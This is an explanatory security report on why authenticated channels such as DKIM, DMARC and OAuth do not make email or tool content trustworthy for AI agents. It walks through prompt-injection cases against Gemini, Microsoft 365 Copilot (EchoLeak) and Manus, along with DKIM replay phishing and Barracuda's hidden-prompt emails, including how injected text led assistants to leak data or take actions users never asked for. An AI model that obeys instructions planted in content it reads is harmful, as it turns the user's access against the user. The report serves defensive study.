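# Trusted instructions and untrusted content in AI systems: why an authenticated channel does not make its contents trustworthy

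## What authentication proves and what a model needs to know

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as by sending mail, editing files, running code or changing a record in a database. Much of what it reads to do this comes from people other than its user. The company that deploys the agent (its operator) writes standing rules, the user types requests, and the software that runs the model adds notes such as the date. When the agent opens an email, a web page or a shared document, its input also includes text written by a stranger.

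Computer security has long had good methods for establishing where data came from. Passwords, encrypted connections and digital signatures all provide authentication, which is proof of which account, server or domain sent or carried something. Authentication does not by itself give the sender authority, which is the right to have the agent follow one's instructions. People seldom confuse the two. When a courier shows a valid badge, nobody concludes that they must obey the letter the courier is carrying. An agent can easily confuse them because of how software presents text to a language model.

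Suppose a bookkeeper connects an assistant to her mailbox and her firm's accounting system, then asks it to handle the morning's mail from suppliers. The assistant signs in with her login over an encrypted connection and fetches a message under the name of a supplier the firm has used for years. The sender writes that the supplier's bank details have changed and asks the assistant to update them before Friday's payments. Every technical check has succeeded. The login was hers, the server was the right one, and the message was in her inbox. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, but criminals often pretend that they have, and the login would succeed in either case.

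### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and predicts which token comes next. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". A developer gives the library a list of messages, each with a role (such as user or assistant) and some content. A template then turns the list into one sequence, inserting control tokens at the message boundaries so that the model can tell the speakers apart. Two chat models trained from the same base model can use quite different control tokens, and each performs much worse with the wrong ones. This is what we would expect if models learn to heed these tokens during training.

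Harmony, the format OpenAI publishes for its open-weight gpt-oss models, shows the assembly in detail. Each message begins with a start marker and a header that names the role, followed by a marker that opens the content and another that closes the message. The system part comes first and holds server-minted metadata, which are facts the serving software itself creates, such as the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff date. Next comes a developer part with the operator's rules and a list of tools. Many people call the developer part the system prompt, and "system message" commonly covers both parts. The user turn follows, then the model's output, then whatever a tool returned, under the tool's name. In the bookkeeper's case, the supplier's email would come last, as the output of the mail tool, in the same vocabulary of tokens as the operator's rules.

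Software can control who places a real marker. Each marker is a reserved token with its own number, and careful serving software converts look-alike characters inside an email into ordinary tokens. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, noted that many implementations failed to do this. In his test with one small Microsoft model, the default setting turned a look-alike into the reserved marker, while a protective setting turned the same characters into six ordinary tokens.

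Even if an outsider cannot forge the markers around a message, the model may still act on the text between them, because no component stops it from treating a sentence in a tool result as an order. OpenAI trains its models to rank conflicting instructions by role, with tool output at the bottom, but the models follow this ranking only as reliably as they learned it.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure how far role markers determine the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a token. Because the wording was identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the trace that the markers leave. They then applied it to 200 real conversations. Text that sounded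 like a user's still registered as user text when they put it inside tool markers, where an email or a web page would sit. The classifier gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, that these messages were user text. The probability for tool output never passed 20 percent.

The classifier's ratings also tracked the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 further trials, the researchers used web pages containing a planted request to leak a file and varied the framing around it. The agent complied 2 percent of the time when the classifier rated the request least user-like and 70 percent of the time when it rated the request most user-like. Even just stating in the page that the request came from the user raised the rating. The framings may also have influenced the model in other ways, but the link between rating and compliance held after the researchers controlled for the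 role each framing declared.

Ye and colleagues probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish the roles better. In a separate test, they found that plain planted commands succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model but one. They attribute this to models recognising familiar attacks, which a model could do without reliably tracking who wrote the text. That would also explain why unfamiliar attacks succeed.

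### Carrier, author, authority

Each piece of text in the sequence has a carrier and an author, and the author may or may not have the authority to give this agent orders. Authentication identifies the carrier and sometimes the author, but it never establishes whether the author has that authority.

The standard definition of data origin authentication, from Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), is "the corroboration that the source of data received is as claimed". The source may be a machine, an account, a domain or a person, depending on the method. The bookkeeper's encrypted connection proves that the data came from her mail provider, which did not write any of it. A mail signature also ties the message to a domain. If the supplier's finance director signs a document with a key that only she holds, the signature is good evidence that she wrote or at least approved it.

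Even if she did, she has no authority to direct another firm's assistant. She can ask the firm to change the details, and the firm can decide. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, call authentication "necessary but insufficient" for the same reason. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack permission for a particular action. They give the example of OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to use their account at another service. An OAuth permission might allow a program to send email, but it does not encode the task, the recipient or the limits on content that the user had in mind. Likewise, if the bookkeeper has given her assistant permission to edit supplier records, that permission covers every edit to every supplier, including one she would strongly object to.

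| Text | Who carried it | Who wrote it | May its author give this agent orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | The serving software | The operator, unless the software inserted text from elsewhere | Yes, for the operator's own words |
| User turn | The user's logged-in session | The user, or the author of whatever the user pasted | Yes, for the user's own words |
| Metadata field | The serving software | The serving software, except for values that it copied from a message, such as a subject line | No; the field supplies facts |
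| Email body | The mail provider, through the user's login | Anyone who can write to the address | No, unless the user delegates |
| Workspace file | The storage service, through the user's access | Anyone who has been able to edit the file | No, unless the user or operator delegates |

The exceptions in the authorship column cause much of the trouble. A developer may insert a customer's text into a system message template, which puts the customer's words in the highest-ranking part of the input. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns against this and advises developers to pass such text through user messages instead. This is an improvement because it lowers the rank of the customer's words, but they still appear where the model normally receives instructions from someone entitled to give them.

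Access lists do not help much either, because they control only who can start a conversation, and the supplier did not need to start one. According to the documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the danger remains even if only the owner can message the assistant, since any page, email or attachment it reads can carry instructions.

The instructions in an email gain legitimate authority only when someone who has authority delegates a limited part of it to them. For example, the bookkeeper might write "make the changes the supplier asks for in this message". The supplier's message then carries her authority, but only as far as she intended. People delegate loosely, though, and an instruction to "deal with anything from suppliers" leaves unclear whether bank details are included. Surapani and colleagues use the similar case of a user who asks an agent to triage some tickets,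 which states a goal and leaves the agent to infer the permitted steps. Stronger authentication would not clarify what either request permits, because nobody doubted who sent it.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own privileges on someone else's behalf. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any customer could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed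 that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. A check for sensitive file names would need updating with every new file, and a ban on writing to the whole directory would block people with a proper reason to write there. He traces the underlying fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who had licensed it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

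Hardy favours solving this with capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because no customer would have one.

The bookkeeper's assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it uses her access rights to act on a stranger's words. The supplier cannot log in to the firm's accounting system and edit a record, but the assistant can, and her login will pass the system's check. OpenAI gives its users a similar example, in which an attacker's email leads an agent to search for bank statements in a mailbox the user gave it access to, and to send them to the attacker.

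*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy failure using a set R of pairs (s, t) such that party s may access resource t. The failure occurs when the agent's action accesses a resource t for which (user, t) ∉ R but (agent, t) ∈ R, where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everybody's salaries, and the agent provides them because it may access the personnel database, although the employee may not.

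Applied literally, this condition does not catch the supplier's instruction. The bookkeeper started the task and is entitled to edit supplier records, so (user, t) ∈ R and no violation is detected. Detecting it requires checking the author of the words instead of the person at the keyboard, which gives (supplier, t) ∉ R. That check depends on knowing whose words prompted each action, and the token sequence holds no reliable record of this once the model has started to mix the sequence's contents.

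Surapani and colleagues do use the wider notion. They treat an instruction hidden in a tool result as a confused-deputy attack, in which the agent acts on outside content with the human user's authority. They therefore want the system to keep one record of who delegated what to whom and another of where each piece of content came from and where it may flow, and to check both when the agent calls a tool. An inbox belongs in both records because the agent needs permission to read it and its messages may contain hostile text.

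### Prompt injection and its indirect form

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a passage but followed instructions in the passage instead. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases, because he thought both arose from developers joining their own instructions and someone else's text into one string.

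Willison also hoped for the same kind of fix, an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 variant already had separate slots, and the attack still worked through the data slot. Within four days, Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to his original post that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the architecture of current models.

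Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, stresses that he coined the term "prompt injection" but did not discover the flaw, and complains that many people took it to mean typing something bad into a chatbot, which is jailbreaking. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, usefully distinguish jailbreaking, which gets a model to violate its safety policies, from prompt injection, which gets a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions.

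In the early demonstrations, the attacker was usually the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks by a third party, who places instructions in content that an agent will read while doing a task for an innocent user. They named this indirect prompt injection. They argued that when a model retrieves outside text, the distinction between data and instructions becomes less clear, and they demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

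Their list of delivery routes already included email and text that a user copies from an attacker's website and pastes into a chat. Pasted text is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on authentication, because the right person logged in and sent the message even though somebody else wrote the pasted words.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, in which an attacker tricks someone with a plausible request. In one case from 2025, outside researchers wrote an email that read like a routine follow-up about a staff reorganisation, and it worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that detecting such a message is as hard for a filter as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The supplier's email poses the same problem, because an honest supplier with a new bank would write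 the same sentences.

### The trouble with the SQL comparison

Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a carelessly written program inserts it into a query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with placeholders and sends the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command.

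In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two problems is dangerous. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, has in mind experienced security staff who assume that prompt injection must have a fix like the one for SQL injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model has no parser that sorts its input this way. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train the model to favour instructions in the right place, mark the data, or scan for attacks, but each of these methods adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

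David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An engineer can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy did with capabilities. David C thinks that with a language model, engineers can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it causes, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for such a model. He fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010 before better defaults reduced it.

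The premise about the missing parser is sound, and measurements by Ye and colleagues support it for the models they probed. The conclusion that the problem will never be fully mitigated is weaker, and David C himself writes only that it may never be. Ye and colleagues leave open whether better design and training could cleanly separate roles inside the model. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would. Still, even a low failure rate falls short of the guarantee that a parameterised query provides. Willison argues that a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks gets a failing grade in application security, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

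David C relays a design rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Once the assistant had opened the supplier's email, it would be unable to do anything to the accounting system, because the supplier can't. This would protect the bank details, but it would also prevent the assistant from entering the invoices for the bookkeeper. Much of the work on enforcement outside the model, including CaMeL, tries to recover some of that usefulness.

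The SQL comparison also overstates how much protection SQL itself has. Suppose somebody built the missing parser and it separated commands from data without error. It would classify "Our new account number is as follows" as data, because the sentence is not a command. The bookkeeper's own request to deal with supplier matters would serve as the command, and the assistant would change the record on a stranger's word. A parameterised query has the same limitation, since it does not check whether the value it stores is true.

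An article from O'Reilly discusses a similar case, in which an email tells a company to wire a supplier its balance. It recommends having the model extract the amount and ordinary software check the payment against a spending limit, the register of approved vendors and the balance in the company's own books rather than the figure in the email. These checks work for a payment, but a change of bank details is harder to verify because the email asks the company to alter the register itself. The company has to confirm the change some other way, perhaps by calling a telephone number it had before the email arrived.

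## An email that passes every authentication check

The email about the supplier's new bank account went through several machines before the assistant read it, and software on most of them checked something. Suppose the supplier uses the domain supplier.example, the bookkeeper's firm uses firm.example, and both have set up every standard email protection. These protections keep many crude forgeries out of the bookkeeper's inbox, but each check establishes only a narrow point.

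### What each check establishes

The supplier's mail server connects to the firm's mail provider and encrypts the connection with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also protects web pages. This stops people on the network between them from reading or altering the message. TLS protects only one connection at a time, so any intermediate server that handles the message can read it, change it and send it on over a new encrypted connection.

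An email has two sender addresses. Readers see one in the From line. The sending server gives the other at the start of delivery, like the return address on an envelope, and most readers never see it. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) uses the domain in the envelope address. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. The firm's provider checks that the connecting server is on that list. SPF doesn't check the From line, so it can pass even when that line names a different domain.

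The supplier's server also adds a signature, following the standard set out in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011). The server computes a hash of the message body, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. It then uses a private key to sign this hash together with the header fields it chooses to cover, such as From, To, Subject and Date. The signature names the signing domain, and the receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records. In the standard's worked example, Joe emails Suzie that his team lost the game and asks if she is hungry. His organisation's outgoing server signs the message with a key that Joe doesn't hold.

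Crocker and colleagues write that a domain claims "some responsibility" for a message by signing it. A valid signature shows that the hashed content "has not changed since it was signed", and it "asserts nothing else" about protecting the message's integrity from end to end. They add that DKIM "is not intended to provide strong cryptographic proof about authorship or contents". A domain can sign false content, and giving a signed message extra credence without assessing the signer can help an attacker. The signing domain does not have to match any address in the message. They also advise signers to be extremely wary of an option to sign only the first part of the body, which lets a later handler append text without breaking the signature.

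A third standard, DMARC, connects these results to the From line. Its current version, by Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, dates from May 2026. The rule is:

DMARC pass = (SPF pass **and** the envelope domain matches the From domain) **or** (DKIM pass **and** the signing domain matches the From domain)

Strict matching requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed matching only requires them to belong to the same organisation's domain, so mail.supplier.example would match supplier.example. One of the two routes is enough.

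A DMARC pass, Herr and Levine write, "indicates only that the use of the Author Domain has been validated", meaning that the owner of the From domain authorised its use. They add that a pass implies no judgement of the message's value or safety. The standard does not cover content analysis, misleading display names, lookalike domains or the authentication of anything smaller than a domain. So if the supplier's receptionist managed to send mail under the finance director's address, DMARC would pass. The supplier would have to prevent that through its own login system.

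Crocker and colleagues name S/MIME and a similar technology, OpenPGP, as the way to prove a message's authorship and contents, which DKIM does not do. With S/MIME, the finance director's mail program signs the message with her own key, and a certificate ties the key to her address. A valid signature shows that somebody holding the key signed these exact contents. The signer is usually the director, but malware on her laptop could also use the key, and she can sign a message containing paragraphs that someone else wrote.

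The last check happens when the assistant opens the mailbox. Its OAuth token shows the mail provider that the bookkeeper approved this program's access, perhaps months before the supplier wrote. The same token lets the assistant read any message in the mailbox, whether it is a signed contract, a newsletter or a fraud attempt.

### How an outsider still chooses the words

An outsider can write the text of a message that passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC in at least five ways:

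| Case | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's own domain | Pass | Pass | Pass | The outsider |
| Compromised account | Pass | Pass | Pass | The intruder |
| Replayed signed message | Pass for the forwarder's domain | Pass for the original signer | Pass through DKIM | Whoever wrote the original |
| Genuine platform notice | Pass | Pass | Pass | The platform, plus strangers who filled in its fields |
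| Thread forwarded by a colleague | Pass | Pass for the colleague's domain | Pass | The colleague, plus everyone quoted below |

In the simplest case, an outsider sends the email from their own domain. Anyone can register a domain, publish the right records and sign their mail, and the messages will pass the checks because the domain's owner authorised them. The outsider may use a domain that looks like the supplier's or copy the supplier's display name, but neither is necessary. An email sent openly under a stranger's own name can also pass, and an assistant that follows instructions it finds in emails will follow the ones in that email too. Emails from outsiders have steered commercial assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Manus.

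An attacker who takes over someone's account can send email from the correct domain. Crocker and colleagues recommend that an outgoing server authenticate whoever submits a message and then sign it, because this keeps private keys off personal devices. This is sensible, but the server will sign for anyone who has the director's password. It is not hard to get passwords from people who aren't expecting a trick. Citizen Lab's *Same Sea, New Phish* (2025) describes an attacker who posed as a US State Department employee and persuaded Keir Giles, an expert on Russian military operations, to create special-purpose passwords for his email accounts and hand them over. These passwords bypassed the normal second login step. Google spotted and blocked the attack, but the passwords were valid.

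A 2026 report by the email security company Barracuda, based on 3.1 billion emails, lists account takeover among the methods attackers use to get past traditional defences. Later that year, Barracuda's researchers ran a controlled attack from a compromised account, using the AI assistant attached to it. According to *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*, a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, traditional security systems missed the activity because every email came from a legitimate, properly authenticated account. The researchers, quoted in Technology Decisions' *AI-enabled email accounts can be an insider threat*, found that the assistant improved the quality and speed of the attack.

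An authenticated email can contain untrusted text without any intruder, as when a colleague forwards the supplier's email to the bookkeeper with the note "can you deal with this?" The firm's own server sends a new message and signs it, and DMARC passes for firm.example. The supplier's paragraphs are now in the body below the colleague's note, and the signature covers both. The results of the original checks don't carry over to the quoted copy. The original email might have failed those checks, and the colleague could have edited the copy. An S/MIME signature would have the same limitation, since it would show that the colleague signed the whole body. To tell the colleague's text from the supplier's, the assistant has to rely on quotation marks and divider lines, which anybody can type.

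### Google's signature on a stranger's paragraph

In April 2025, Gmail users received a fraudulent message from what looked like Google's no-reply address. It said that law enforcement had subpoenaed the contents of the recipient's account. It also linked to a fake support page on Google Sites, where anyone with an account can build a page. *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack*, published by the mail authentication company EasyDMARC, describes the attack in detail, starting with the copy that a worried friend of the writer received.

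Google itself had generated and signed the message. Its systems sent a security notice when someone granted an app access to an account, and the notice included the app's name. The name field accepted whole paragraphs, so the person who registered the app could write most of the text in the notice. Google's server signed that text along with the rest. The attacker received the notice at an address they controlled, and a forwarding service passed it on to the victims.

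When Gmail checked the forwarded copy, SPF passed for the forwarding service's domain, which did not match the domain in the From line. The forwarder's DKIM signature did not match it either, but Google's original signature was still intact and did match. DMARC requires only one matching result, so it passed too, and all three results were correct under their standards.

Sending a signed message on to new recipients in this way is called DKIM replay. In 2011, Crocker and colleagues described how a spammer could get one message signed by a reputable provider, then re-send it in bulk. They could offer only partial remedies. A DKIM signature is not tied to the final delivery address, which also lets it survive legitimate forwarding.

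According to The Hacker News' *Phishers Exploit Google Sites and DKIM Replay* (2025), Google said it had rolled out fixes. EasyDMARC's staff later wrote that Google had limited what an app name may contain, but that other gaps remained. PayPal had the same problem. Moonlock's *Convincing phishing campaign is spoofing a Google email* describes notices that PayPal's own servers sent in February 2025, which carried a scammer's message about a fraudulent laptop purchase and a phone number to call. Tech.co's *Clever New Scam Targets Gmail Users* explains that adding a new address to a PayPal account triggered a genuine notice, which a mailing list then forwarded to victims.

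*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a working draft dated 1 November 2026, is a proposal for addressing the replay half of the problem. Every server that forwards a message would add its own signature recording the sender and recipient addresses for that step. A receiver could then see that Google had sent its notice to one address and that somebody else had sent it on to thousands. This should make bulk replay much harder, but it would help less with a single targeted message. Clayton and colleagues accept that counting copies doesn't help when a receiver sees only one, and that a signer may struggle to recognise an individual malicious message.

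The app-name field is a separate flaw that better mail signatures would not fix. Even without the replay, the notice arrived in the first mailbox with Google's valid signature and a paragraph written by a stranger. An assistant reading that mailbox would have had excellent evidence that Google sent the message, but none about who wrote that paragraph.

### Calendar invitations that Gemini read

The sender of a calendar invitation also fills in its title and other fields. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, studied what happened when an attacker put instructions for the assistant in those fields. They tested Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a way to send an invitation, an email or a shared document. Such an invitation can come from a real account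 through Google's own service and arrive in a calendar that the user has properly logged in to.

Gemini's design already included some separation. One model, the orchestrator, planned each task and called specialised agents for mail, calendar, home devices and phone functions. Each agent's working context was private, and only the orchestrator could call another agent. But the calendar agent was designed to return event titles, and the orchestrator read whatever it returned, so the attacker's words in a title reached the orchestrator as the correct answer to the user's question.

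In the demonstrations, the user asked about upcoming events and the assistant then did something the user had not requested. It deleted an appointment, turned on a boiler, opened a window, joined a video call with the camera running, or sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. In many runs it acted only after the user's next ordinary remark, such as a thank-you, so the last message before the action did come from the user. Text in the subject line of an email also caused the assistant to join the video call and to leak email subjects.

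The paper covers 14 scenarios in five classes:

- misleading the assistant for one session
- planting false entries in its long-term memory
- misusing the tools of the agent that read the text
- calling a different agent
- launching other apps on the phone

The researchers did not run all 14 scenarios themselves. For the memory scenario, they rely on another researcher's earlier demonstration, and they argue that the phishing and worm scenarios are feasible based on what the other attacks achieved. They rate 73 percent of the threats as high to critical, but their listed ratings put 10 of the 14, or 71 percent, in that range.

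Those ratings combine the researchers' scores for impact and likelihood. Nearly every attack scored "very likely" because it required a laptop, an email address, less than a day of preparation and a common request from the user. The likelihood score therefore measures how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it succeeds. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that the instructions take effect when the user asks about calendar events, and that even this "isn't guaranteed".

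Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect injected instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers filmed the attacks on production services. The researchers estimate that their own proposed defences would reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Because Google has since changed its defences, the study is weak evidence about how today's Gemini would behave, but it is good evidence that separating agents does not help when the harmful text is part of the output that one agent is supposed to pass to another.

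### The Barracuda sample

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda published its analysis of a phishing campaign whose emails targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence. Its From and To addresses were the same mailbox, it came from a public-sector domain, and it carried a trusted spam confidence score. These features helped it pass filters that rely on reputation. The email contained a password-protected attachment for the human, with the password in the message, and hidden text that could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

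Barracuda did not state how common the campaign was, and Mascellino does not give the sample's SPF, DKIM or DMARC results. The features he does list are weaker evidence than authentication. Matching From and To addresses could result from a forged header or a hijacked mailbox, and a public-sector domain indicates what kind of organisation registered the name.

Mail software produces the spam score, so an assistant might reasonably treat it as a fact from a trusted source. But the software can base its estimate partly on words that the outsider chose. IT Brew, a technology news site, reported in 2026 on phishing emails padded with invisible filler, in one case an entire romance novel, apparently to make AI-based spam filters classify them as harmless. The researchers who found them had not seen the trick work. However, Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing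 attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda has identified more than a million phishing emails with hidden filler and considers the method effective against both older and AI-based filters.

Another of Barracuda's examples closely resembles the bookkeeper's situation. An invoice email contained a hidden block instructing the summarising assistant to add a fake priority item about changing a vendor's payment details. The assistant needed no access to the accounting system, because an employee who trusted the summary could make the change and send the money.

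### Known senders and allowlists

The firm might reply that its assistant could read mail only from senders on an allowlist, a list of approved senders. People rightly believe a supplier of ten years more readily than a stranger, and it would be strange to forbid software from doing the same.

If the firm has forty suppliers, an allowlist does reduce the possible senders from anyone with an email account to the people and systems that can send from those forty organisations. It also makes bad messages easier to trace. Herr and Levine describe mail that passes DMARC as reliably associated with the From domain, so a receiver can build up a reputation for that domain. A stranger using a throwaway domain has no comparable reputation to lose. After a suspicious message from supplier.example, the firm knows whom to telephone and can suspend the entry.

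To get these benefits, the firm has to match the list against the domain that its own mail provider has validated. It can't rely on the display name or on a statement inside the message that the checks passed. Receiving servers commonly record their results in a header, but that header is unsigned, and Clayton and colleagues warn that handlers can add or remove unsigned headers without detection.

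Even a well-kept list of approved senders can let through untrusted content. If supplier.example is on the list, emails from an intruder in the finance director's account there will get through. If the list includes a company that sends automatic notices, it also lets through whatever strangers can type into the notices' fields, as happened with Google and PayPal. Colleagues have to be on the list too, so everything they forward gets through.

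Some lists also grow without anyone choosing to add to them. Google Calendar can be set to add invitations automatically only if the sender is known, but Nassi and colleagues point out that people who have already exchanged mail or invitations with the user may count as known. They expect most users to keep the default, partly because Google warns that the stricter setting may reveal to senders that they are not among the user's contacts. Some likely attackers are also people the victim knows well, such as a spouse, boss or colleague who wants to find out where the victim is.

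The more serious problem is that a long relationship gives the firm good reason to believe a supplier's invoice is genuine, but not to let the supplier edit the firm's records. If the assistant changed bank details whenever an approved supplier asked, anyone who broke into one of the forty suppliers' mailboxes could redirect payments meant for that supplier. The firm's money would be only as safe as the weakest of those suppliers' passwords, and criminals would have more reason to attack the mailboxes.

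So the firm can use the list to decide what the assistant reads, but it needs a separate rule for what the assistant may do afterwards. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and vendor changes. The firm should require that approval for its oldest suppliers too, since they are the ones a fraudster would most like to impersonate.

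## Email bodies that steered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Manus

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, could pick up a stranger's email while answering a question about something else. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could use such an email to extract an employee's private data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. Another team, Salt Labs, later got Manus, an agent that can read its user's Gmail, to run code from an email.

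### How a stranger's email ended up beside private files

Copilot's underlying model doesn't know private details about a firm, such as what it pays its auditors. When an employee asks a question, Copilot therefore searches her mailbox, stored files and chat history, as well as the firm's internal sites. It then copies relevant passages into the model's input along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. In the discoverers' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) points out that only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but that its search exposes it to threats from outside. Anyone who can email an employee can add to the material that Copilot searches.

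The email still has to turn up in the search. Retrieval software commonly ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question, and whoever writes an email controls what it appears to be about. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the test email for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks Copilot about the auditors' fee. Copilot finds the auditors' letter and also a stranger's email that seems relevant, and both go into the same sequence of tokens. In the researchers' demonstration, instructions in the email led the model to take sensitive details from the rest of its input and put them inside a web address in its answer. When the chat window displayed the answer, it automatically contacted that address, which sent the details to the attacker's server. This is a "zero-click" attack because the victim only has to ask Copilot a question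 and doesn't have to open the email or follow a link.

Microsoft had defenses against parts of this attack. One filter screened incoming text for injected instructions, another removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule let the chat window contact only approved domains. The filters missed the instructions and links they were meant to catch. The browser rule worked as written, but one approved Microsoft service fetched content from outside addresses on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own domain.

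The outsider never had to break the login, the access rights or the list of approved domains:

| Step | Check that succeeded | Question it left open |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Delivery, with DKIM and DMARC if the outsider set them up | May this sender instruct the firm's assistant? |
| Copilot searches | The employee's login and access rights | Who wrote each passage? |
| The model writes its answer | None beyond the earlier login and the filter, which had let the email through | Whose words led the model to pick out private details? |
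| The chat window contacts the address | The domain was on the approved list | Who chose this address, and who will receive the data? |

The employee's access rights did limit the damage. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Copilot could reach only what she could open, though that might include sensitive material. This limit stops one employee from reading another's files through Copilot, but an outsider whose instructions Copilot follows still benefits from whatever access the employee has, which is broad for a bookkeeper.

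Ravia in effect describes Hardy's confused deputy, and proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model draw on trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. The definition is useful because it counts the violation as soon as the model follows a stranger's instructions about what to do with the auditors' letter, even if a later filter stops the data from leaving.

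Copilot normally cites the sources behind an answer, which would have given the bookkeeper a clue that an outside email was involved, but the researchers found that the email could also make the model omit the citation. A citation written by the model is weak evidence of where an answer came from, because anyone who can influence the model can influence the citation. The search software could instead list the items it retrieved, and an email could not remove an entry from that list. In this attack, though, the bookkeeper would have seen the list only after the answer was on her screen and the data had leaked.

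### Five months from report to repair

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), according to the public record reproduced by GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rated it 7.5 in its vulnerability database. Both judged that the attack works over a network, is not complex, needs no privileges or user interaction, and seriously affects confidentiality. Only Microsoft counted a small effect on data integrity. Microsoft also marked the flaw's "scope" as changed, meaning that a weakness in one component affects resources under a different security authority, while NIST marked it as unchanged. Microsoft's scope rating seems closer to what happened, since a message from outside the firm gained influence over files inside it.

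The record also classifies EchoLeak as an injection flaw, in which software fails to neutralise special elements in text that another component will use. This definition fits the incoming email much less well than it fits how the data left, which was through the chat window acting on a web address in Copilot's answer. The email fits poorly because it can instruct a model in plain sentences. Ravia considers it inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect this email as an attack, and notes that good collections of real attacks for training detectors are scarce.

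According to Fortune (2025), the researchers spent about three months on reverse engineering. An attacker who had the finished method would have needed far less effort. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw as automatable and its potential technical impact as total.

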